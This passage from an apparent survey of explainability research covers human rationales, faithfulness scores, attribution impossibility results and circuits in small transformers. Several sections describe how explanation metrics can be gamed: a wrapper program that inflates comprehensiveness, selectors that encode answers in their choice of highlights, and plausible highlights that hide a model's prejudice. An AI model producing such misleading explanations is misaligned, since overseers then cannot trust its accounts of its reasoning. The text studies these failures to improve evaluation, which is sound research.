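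Annotators also differed in how much they marked. Of four people, the least thorough marked an average of 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. The most thorough annotator marked 80% of the phrases that the least thorough one did, but the least thorough marked only 40% of the most thorough one's. An attribution that perfectly matched one annotator's phrases would score poorly against the other's.

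DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark *all* the evidence in some of the ERASER datasets. In film reviews, the exhaustive marks covered 19% of the text, compared with 7% to 9% for the original ones. In articles about medical trials, they covered 4.5%, compared with about 1.4%. The samples were not identical, but the gap suggests that at least half the evidence had gone unmarked. Exhaustive marking is slow and expensive, though. Medical professionals needed about 31 minutes per article, at a cost of $13.

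They also measured how well people agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across six datasets. For three of these, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which inflates kappa because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

For images, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred picture with a question and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. The sharpened regions became a map of the evidence. When people did not know the answer in advance, they sometimes stopped too early. For example, someone counting players might sharpen two, answer "two" and miss a third.

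Das and colleagues then checked the maps by asking other people to answer from the partly sharpened pictures. These people were right 78.7% of the time with maps made by people who knew the answer, and 75.2% with maps made by people who did not. With the whole picture in focus, people were right 80.0% of the time, only slightly more often than with the better maps. This is a good test of a rationale because it directly measures whether a competent person can answer from the marked evidence alone.

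The same study shows why scores for matching human evidence need a baseline. The best model's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human ones, compared with 0.62 between people. But a map that highlighted the centre of every picture, regardless of the question, reached 0.46, because people tend to ask about whatever is in the middle.

### Where the evidence is, but not how it supports the answer

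Zaidan and colleagues noticed that one annotator had marked four phrases as reasons to call a review positive, while another had highlighted parts of the same phrases as reasons to call it negative. One phrase began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Both annotators found the relevant words but drew opposite conclusions. A rationale records only where the words are, so it cannot show which annotator read them correctly.

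The usual scores for evidence match have the same limitation. One of the most common is token F1. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's highlighted words that the person also marked. Recall, $R$, is the share of the person's marked words that the model highlighted. The score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the birth-date question, a person would mark six words, "3 May 1899" and "20 June 1903". Suppose a model relies only on the two years, which are enough to settle the question. The person marked both of those words, so $P=1$, but they are only two of the six, so $R=1/3$ and $F_1=0.5$. On ERASER's overlap test, where a match needs an overlap of more than half, the model scores zero. A model that compares only the days of the month would highlight "3" and "20" and get exactly the same scores. The sound model is penalized for using less text than the annotator marked, and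 neither score distinguishes it from the unsound one.

### Testing human rationales on models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ERASER's measures of faithfulness, do not depend on human marks, so researchers can use them to test the marks themselves. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the rationale, $x\setminus r$ the input without the rationale, and $p(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives to its answer $y$. Then

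$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y|x)-p(y|x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(y|x)-p(y|r)$$

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. Without the rationale, the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With the rationale alone, it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. These are good scores because the model needed the marked words and little else.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied these measures to human rationales from six datasets, using four kinds of model. It subtracted sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better. The human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. Since every model was tested on the same rationales,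 these scores must depend heavily on the model.

Their examples include faults in the marks and faults in the way a model or measure handles them.

| Example | Sufficiency (1 is best) | Comprehensiveness | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about when an album came out | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotator left out the album's title |
| A comment containing two personal attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 | The annotator marked only one attack |
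| A man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" in the other | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model had not learned that the two words conflict |
| A harmless comment with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model answers "no attack" even when it sees no text |

The harmless comment shows why Carton and colleagues normalise the scores. They first find the probability that the model gives to the same answer when it sees an empty input, $p(y|\varnothing)$. The difference between this and $p(y|x)$ is what the whole text contributes, and they express both measures as shares of it:

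$$\text{NormSuff}=\frac{p(y|r)-p(y|\varnothing)}{p(y|x)-p(y|\varnothing)},\qquad \text{NormComp}=\frac{p(y|x)-p(y|x\setminus r)}{p(y|x)-p(y|\varnothing)}$$

The normalised scores are limited to between 0 and 1. If the model in the worked example gives its answer a probability of 0.30 on an empty input, the rationale's normalised sufficiency is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, and its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. If the model instead gives the answer a probability of 0.84 on an empty input, normalised sufficiency drops to 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. The raw sufficiency is the same in both cases, although in the second the rationale adds almost nothing to the empty-input probability.

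Normalisation explained some of the differences between classes. The rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input. In a fact-checking dataset, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for false claims than for true ones, but normalisation largely eliminated this difference. Similar differences remained in film reviews and reading questions. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so the same marked evidence can score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model.

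A rationale can score low and still be a good standard for correct reasoning. The measures test what one model does with the marked words, and a model that hasn't learned that sitting and lying down conflict will fail even when the evidence is excellent. The test that Das and colleagues used is better for judging the marks because it relies on people who can answer the question.

### More than one sufficient set of evidence

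A film review may contain ten complaints, any three of which would show that the reviewer disliked the film, so an annotator and a model could rely on different ones. Zaidan and colleagues trained one simple classifier only on the marked phrases and another only on the rest of the text. The second did better, no doubt partly because it had far more text to learn from. Even so, the unmarked text contained plenty of usable evidence.

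Carton and colleagues measured this redundancy by deleting random words from the rationales, a few at a time. The remaining words stayed sufficient for longer in film reviews and Wikipedia comments than in reading questions that draw on several sentences, where sufficiency fell quickly because the pieces of evidence depended on each other. So evidence match is a fairer standard for questions like the birth-date one, where a model needs both dates, than for judging the tone of a review. The supporting facts in question-answering datasets such as HotpotQA are closer to the birth-date case.

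The problem is worse with pictures. Das and colleagues point out that if a map covering the cat is enough to identify the animal, any larger map that includes the cat is also enough. There is also no clear smallest map, because people can often still answer with random pixels blacked out.

### When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

Some systems have two parts, a selector that picks words from the input and a predictor that answers using only those words. This restriction does not guarantee that the selected words faithfully explain the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the two parts train together, the selection itself can encode the answer. For instance, the selector might pick a full stop whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor would then be right whenever the selector was,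 and its answer would depend on the highlighted punctuation, but the selector would have done all the reasoning, and the highlighting would not show it.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this in existing systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions of its highlights, without seeing any words. For one design, the classifier guessed correctly on 69% of film reviews, where chance was 50%, and on 41% of news articles, where chance was 25%. The positions therefore contained information about the decision, although, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors used it.

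Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define the problem more generally. An explanation encodes the answer if knowing that the selector chose those inputs provides information about the answer beyond what their content provides. For example, a comma tells a reader nothing about a film, but knowing that the selector picked it reveals the verdict. They report that explanations written by a language model also encoded the answer on a task they tested.

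Human rationales can also give away the answer. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, annotators decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. If it followed or contradicted, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence. If the answer was "neither", they were allowed to mark words only in the second. Anyone who knows these rules can therefore identify every "neither" from the position of the marks, without reading the sentences.

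This makes one of Carton and colleagues' more encouraging results harder to interpret. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with rationales alone than with full texts, at least after they retrained it on rationales. The marks may have helped by removing distracting text, but on e-SNLI they may also have revealed the answer. Leakage also affects evidence match. A system can reproduce the e-SNLI marks reliably only if it has already worked out whether the answer is "neither", so a high match partly measures whether it got the answer right.

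Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a check in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked inputs, tries to predict the answer from the parts of the input the selector chose. Because this model did not train with the selector, it should not have learned to read an answer encoded in the selector's choices. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that two simple ways of encoding the answer still get the best possible score.

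### Raising the score without changing the reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of what can happen when developers reward human-looking evidence. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change its answer. Human annotators would rarely mark a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so a selector trained to imitate them highlights "disappointed" instead, which makes the model's prejudice look like an innocent misreading.

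*UNIREX*, a method for training models to highlight their evidence, makes it easy to see how a match can improve separately from the reasoning. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train a task model $F_{\text{task}}$, which answers, and an extractor $F_{\text{ext}}$, which highlights, to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(F_{\text{task}})+\alpha_f\,L_{\text{faith}}(F_{\text{task}})+\alpha_p\,L_{\text{plaus}}(F_{\text{ext}})$$

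The three terms penalise wrong answers, poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the faithfulness term), and departures from the human marks (the plausibility term), with $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_p$ weighting the last two. If the extractor is a separate network, the plausibility term changes only the extractor. With $\alpha_f=0$, the highlights could then come to match the human marks perfectly while the task model answered every question as before. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues include the faithfulness term, which trains the task model to depend on the highlighted words.

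The faithfulness scores can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues wrapped an ordinary classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. Detection is easy because the cut-up texts look unnatural. The program passes whole reviews to the classifier unchanged. When it receives only the highlighted words, it reports complete confidence in the answer that came with them. It reports no confidence in that answer when those words are missing.

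For highlights based on attention, Hsia and colleagues' program raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's F1 score on whole reviews. Even randomly chosen highlights reached 0.65, while the best ordinary method scored 0.38. Comprehensiveness can therefore rise sharply without any improvement in the explanation or the reasoning. Because Hsia and colleagues built the program to expose this weakness, their results don't show that ordinary training exploits it.

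*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower version of the same problem. A score may measure quality well for the systems on which researchers first tested it. As developers build new systems mainly to raise the score, those systems become less like the original ones, and the score may gradually become a less accurate measure of quality.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal at all. People consult an explanation to find out how a model reached its decision, and rewarding the model for being convincing serves a different purpose. When the decision is wrong, a more convincing explanation is more misleading. They argue that people who can understand the steps a model took can judge for themselves whether those steps are plausible. This is their answer to the objection that an explanation is useless if nobody finds it believable.

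### Language models that pick their own evidence

Current language models can quote the words that support their answers. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared quotations from four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with the words that people marked. On short English film reviews, agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 for signs that employers had exploited vulnerable people to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which articles tend to describe with more obvious keywords.

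On claims about climate change, agreement with the human marks was low (kappa of 0.12 to 0.24), but kappa among the three human annotators was only 0.36. One claim said that the polar bear population has been growing but named no place or period, so annotators had to guess which statistics were relevant. Low agreement with the human marks is weak evidence against a model when the humans disagree this much.

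Agreement with human marks did not track a model's ability either. On the forced-labour articles, Gemma 3 had the lowest average F1 score for its answers but some of the highest agreement. Brandl and Eberle measured agreement only on articles the model had classified correctly.

Brandl and Eberle also masked the chosen words and measured how the models' answers changed. The words the models picked generally mattered at least as much to their answers as the words people picked. The most influential words in each set were masked first, so this comparison shows both sets at their best. Even so, a model's departures from the human marks sometimes made its explanation more faithful, and a score based on evidence match would have penalised them. The models are small by current standards, so the exact levels of agreement may not apply to newer systems.

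Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that plausible reasons do not identify what produced a decision. For language models that explain human choices, Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a believable reason for it, and identifying what caused it. A system that predicts the choice and then invents a reason can do the first two without the third. If that system would pass the same evaluation as one that identifies the cause, passing the evaluation does not show that a system has explained the choice.

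The argument applies equally to evidence that people mark. A developer could combine a classifier that reacts to "Iran" with a separate highlighter that has learned which parts of a review people mark. Comparing the highlights with people's marks would not be enough to distinguish this pair from a model that bases its answers on the highlighted words.

### When the marks are complete

Human marks are a much better standard when a dataset's builders can ensure that nothing is missing. Carton and colleagues expected complete rationales in four of their six datasets. For one set of film-review sentences, annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase, and Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to select the strongest ones, so no annotator could overlook a phrase. In another dataset, answering each question required two to four particular sentences. Even so, on RoBERTa, the rationales for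 these multi-sentence questions ranked only fourth in comprehensiveness, behind those for full film reviews, whose annotators had not tried to mark everything.

Synthetic data can provide a stronger guarantee, because the program that writes each passage also determines what evidence it contains. For the birth-date question, a program could invent the names, state each date once and randomise everything else. Both dates would then be necessary for a reliable answer, and no other part of the passage would help. An accurate attribution that missed one of the dates would be strong evidence of faulty reasoning, although finding both would not show that the model compared them correctly. The randomisation is essential because, if the program always introduced the older person first, a model could answer from the order of the names without using the dates.

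## Can two models use the same inputs and compute different things?

Two models can depend on the same inputs to the same degree and still combine them by different rules. The simplest case has two inputs and can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers have proved this more generally for some of the most popular attribution methods, and found trained networks that get the same answers from the same inputs in different ways.

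### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The AND rule outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, the OR rule outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the average rule outputs their mean. All three rules output 1 on the input (1,1) and 0 on the baseline (0,0).

As the inputs of (1,1) switch on one after the other, the first adds nothing under AND and the second adds 1. Under OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Under the average rule, each adds 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each input a Shapley value of

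$$\text{AND: }\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac12,\qquad \text{OR: }\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12,\qquad \text{average: }\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the rules either. For values between 0 and 1, the rules can be written as $x_1x_2$, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. At the point $(t,t)$ on the line from the baseline to the input, their gradients with respect to $x_1$ are $t$, $1-t$ and 1/2. Each gradient averages 1/2 along the line.

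*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) uses the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing" as an example of OR, because either adjective is enough to make the review negative. A model that needed both adjectives could give them the same Shapley values here as a model that used OR, but it would misjudge a review that only called the film boring.

The input (1,0) does separate the rules, but their outputs already differ there, so nobody would need an attribution to notice.

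| Rule | Output on (1,1) | Shapley values on (1,1) | Output on (1,0) | Interaction term on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Masking one input at a time distinguishes the three rules in this case. Switching off either input lowers the output by 1 under AND and by 1/2 under the average rule, and doesn't change it under OR. But a rule that outputs 1 whenever the two inputs are equal gets the same masking scores as AND, because its output also drops from 1 to 0 when either input is switched off. The two rules still differ on (0,0), where AND outputs 0 and the equality rule outputs 1.

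### What interaction terms add

The last column of the table comes from a pairwise interaction term:

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction effect of two inputs is the effect of switching on both, minus the effects of switching on each alone. It is positive when the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) treats it as the equivalent of a second derivative for inputs that are either present or absent, and notes that it is zero when the two inputs don't interact.

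Shapley values hide this information because they divide every interaction equally among the inputs involved. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) credits the proof to Harsanyi in 1963. If $I(S)$ is the effect that belongs to the group of inputs $S$ and to no smaller group within it, then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Under AND, neither input has an effect by itself, so each gets 1/2, which is half of the pair's effect of 1. Under OR, each input has an effect of 1 by itself and gets half of the pair's effect of −1, so its total is also 1/2.

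For a model with two binary inputs, the Shapley values add up to $f(1,1)-f(0,0)$ and their difference is $f(1,0)-f(0,1)$, but they don't determine $f(1,0)+f(0,1)$. Given the baseline output $f(0,0)$, that sum is the only missing number, and the interaction term determines it. Together, these values give the model's output on all four possible inputs.

Larger functions have the same problem. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the point (1,1,1), with independent inputs that each have mean zero. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. The paper proposes scoring $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a group.

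The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the length of a text. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs. They handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a small share of the possible interactions matter. On three datasets of long texts, their method reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for single inputs did.

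Even a perfect list of interactions would not show how the model compares the birth dates. For the model that is certain with both dates and undecided otherwise, the interaction between the dates is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, whether the model picks the earlier date, the later date or the lower day of the month. The interaction does show that the model needs the dates together, which rules out a model that reacts to only one of them. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents another interaction method, describes finding the combinations that matter as a precursor to finding out how a model computes with them.

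### A theorem about popular attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an ambiguity like the one between the AND and OR rules affects a whole class of methods. They asked what can be inferred from an attribution about how a model's output would change if an input changed. This is close to asking whether the model reasons correctly, since a model that compares birth dates soundly has to change its answer when someone swaps the dates.

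The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one reference input or a distribution of them. A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based method, have both properties.

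Even with a single input, completeness alone can make two different models get the same attribution. Suppose two models score loan applications by income, and both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at an applicant's income of $50,000. The first model's score rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at 0.8 at $40,000 and then falls. Any complete method must give income an attribution of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in both cases, yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Conversely, two models that respond identically to income around $50,000 will get different attributions if their outputs at the baseline differ.

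Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of inputs. Choose any way the output might respond to one input near its current value, and choose any attribution score. Some model has both. Someone who relies only on the scores to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that a model with the contrasting behaviour lacks it. Each is measured for the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No method based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than such guesses.

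The proof needs three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the last condition. Words that are either present or absent do not meet the first, so the theorem doesn't directly cover word masking. But the AND and OR rules show that word scores can be ambiguous for a similar reason.

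The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it could be too pessimistic about the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other methods based only on small input changes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. These results suggest that the problem also arises in practice, at least for those two questions.

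There are several ways around the limit. Most attribution methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable by definition for a sufficiently small change in the input. Another option is to skip attribution and run the model repeatedly with the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for ten pixels of an X-ray that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that were sensitive to those pixels, with no false alarms. This assumes a cap on how steeply the model's output can change.

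The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, linearity or both. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* has neither property, because it uses scores only to rank a model's components, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Such methods may still be unreliable, but this proof doesn't show that they are.

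Other limits may apply. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Neural networks trained on the same task sometimes learn different computations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, in this case 59. A twelve-hour clock wraps around at 12, for example, so 10 + 3 = 1.

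Many of the networks had learned to place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour version, the number 10 would sit at 300° and 3 at 90°. A network using what the paper calls the Clock algorithm adds the angles, gets 390°, which is the same as 30°, and reads off 1. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$

and the network does this multiplication with its attention layer.

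The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, lies at 15° too, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies on the same line on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding its slice of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer's angle. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which its ordinary layers can easily compute, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

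The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

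Networks make up for this weakness by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and with all six it was always right, whereas a Clock network was always right with three circles.

An accurate attribution would mark both numbers as important in either network, because changing either number changes the sum. The attribution would do the same for a network that had memorised all 3,481 possible sums, which might fail on any pair missing from its training data. Attention weights would not help with the Pizza network, because Zhong and colleagues fixed its attention to be the same for every input.

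*The Clock and the Pizza* used two other measurements to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza network, the gradients for the two numbers pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the Clock network. A heat map would not show this difference because it reduces each gradient to a single number. The paper also compared each algorithm's formula with the Pizza network's actual scores, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%.

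Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced learned attention with constant attention, networks switched from Clock to Pizza, and the switching point depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail how the others solved it.

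*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference is less fundamental because Clock and Pizza networks both follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial clues. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13. Only 8 is on both lists. Similarly, each neuron in the networks responds to a limited set of possible answers, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

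This is compatible with the earlier findings, because McCracken and colleagues accept that the two kinds of network carry out the general plan with very different circuits. Whether the networks "compute the same thing" depends on how detailed the description is. To judge whether a model reasons correctly, we need a description detailed enough to predict its mistakes. An account that leaves out the midpoint would not predict that a Pizza network with one circle fails on numbers from opposite sides of the circle.

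### Matching brackets with almost any attention

The link between attention and computation can be even weaker. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in a string of balanced brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A programmer would solve this by keeping a list of open brackets, and a person asked to mark the evidence would mark the most recent one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on that bracket, which suggested that the networks were keeping such a list.

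Wen and colleagues worked out what attention has to look like in a transformer that solves the task perfectly for strings of any length. They assumed that the transformer has two layers and a "minimal" first layer, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and on how many brackets are open at that point. Their balance condition concerns the scores that the second layer gives to earlier brackets before softmax:

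$$\bigl(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}}\bigr)^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\,\bigl(e_q-e_{q'}\bigr)=0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's vectors for a matching pair of brackets. The vectors $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ belong to any two closing brackets that the model might have just read while at least one other bracket is still open. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ turn these vectors into keys and queries. In words, the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must stay the same whichever closing bracket the model has just read.

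A constant gap lets matched pairs cancel out. Suppose an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner. If the partner's value vector points the opposite way and is twice as long, the pair contributes $2v-2v=0$. The task requires this because a closed pair has no effect on what can come next. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders from a long enough run of pairs would outweigh the brackets that are still open.

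Uniform attention trivially meets the balance condition because every bracket gets the same score, so every gap is zero. Pairs then cancel as long as their value vectors are equal and opposite. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can produce balanced strings of any length, and the models of this kind that they trained reached over 99% accuracy. The attention would look the same in a model that only counted brackets and ignored their types.

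The condition also allows attention that looks nearly random, because it fixes the gap within each matched pair but not the pair's weight relative to other brackets. Once the matched pairs cancel, only the open brackets contribute, each in its own direction. Later layers need to detect which directions are present, so the exact weights hardly matter.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not focus on the last open bracket. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. With one version of the minimal first layer, the difference was only 0.24, so training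 does not always produce the variety of attention patterns that is possible in theory.

The models were also much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, which suggests that they had not fully learned the intended rule. Training them to keep attention closer to the balance condition improved their results on long strings.

Tidy attention patterns can also mislead. When Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, one layer attended to closing brackets. This pattern had nothing to do with copying, though a person might take it as a sign that the model was parsing the string. Transformers can carry information forward through connections that bypass attention.

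Wen and colleagues state that their results don't contradict research that reconstructs the whole circuit behind a particular model's behaviour. The results concern methods that examine one attention pattern or one weight matrix in isolation. The balance condition shows why the wider view helps, since seeing that a matched pair cancels requires looking at the value vectors as well as the attention.

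### Where a model looks and what it finds there

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar objection to saliency maps, which show which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a picture of a dog looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever answer the map is meant to explain.

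Researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, so readers can't see whether the maps for wrong answers look the same. A map that highlights the dog looks like good evidence for "husky", but much less so if the map for "flute" highlights the dog too. Comparing the maps for several answers is a quick way to check for this.

Rudin's solution is to use models simple enough for people to read in full. For example, a list of three rules predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age and the number of past crimes. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. Readers can see whether such a list needs both of two facts or just either one. Simple models like this work better for decisions based on a table of facts than for tasks that need a large language model.

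Another response is to make the maps more informative. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) build on a method that divides credit for the model's output backwards through the layers to the pixels. Their version lets credit pass only through a chosen internal channel, which produces a separate map for that channel. To find out what the channel responds to, they collect the pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction.

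They applied this to a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three faces, an ordinary heat map highlighted the eyes each time. The channels revealed different reasons:

| Predicted age | Features the model used around the eyes |
|---|---|
| 3–7 | Large irises and round eyes |
| 25–32 | More of the white of the eye, and more visible eyebrows |
| 60 and over | Heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs |

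In another case, an ordinary map for a northern flicker highlighted the bird's head, but the separate channels showed that the most important single feature was the dotted pattern on its body.

This answers part of Rudin's objection, because the method can distinguish two maps of the same region by what the model detected there. People still have to decide what each channel represents, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective. The method also assigns each channel a share of the credit, so the AND and OR problem recurs inside the network. If wrinkles and tear sacs each get half the credit for "60 and over", the model might need both features, or either one might be enough.

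For the birth-date question, a similar method for text might identify the model that compares days of the month by showing that it didn't use the years. But a model that picks the earlier year and one that picks the later year could use the same channels in the same proportions. Telling them apart would require an intervention, such as swapping the dates.

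## If a model names the right sources, did it use and connect them?

A model can name the right sources without connecting the facts in them, and sometimes without using the sources at all. It outputs both an answer and the evidence for it, and may produce the two in different ways. Researchers have tested this with supporting facts, where a model lists the passages needed to answer a multi-step question, and with citations, where it attaches a source to each statement it writes.

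### Finding both facts separately

HotpotQA is a dataset of about 113,000 questions, each marked with the facts that support its answer. In the dataset's usual form, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain those facts. Models get one score for the answer and another for naming the supporting facts. Researchers had treated both scores as rough tests of whether a model connects information from different places.

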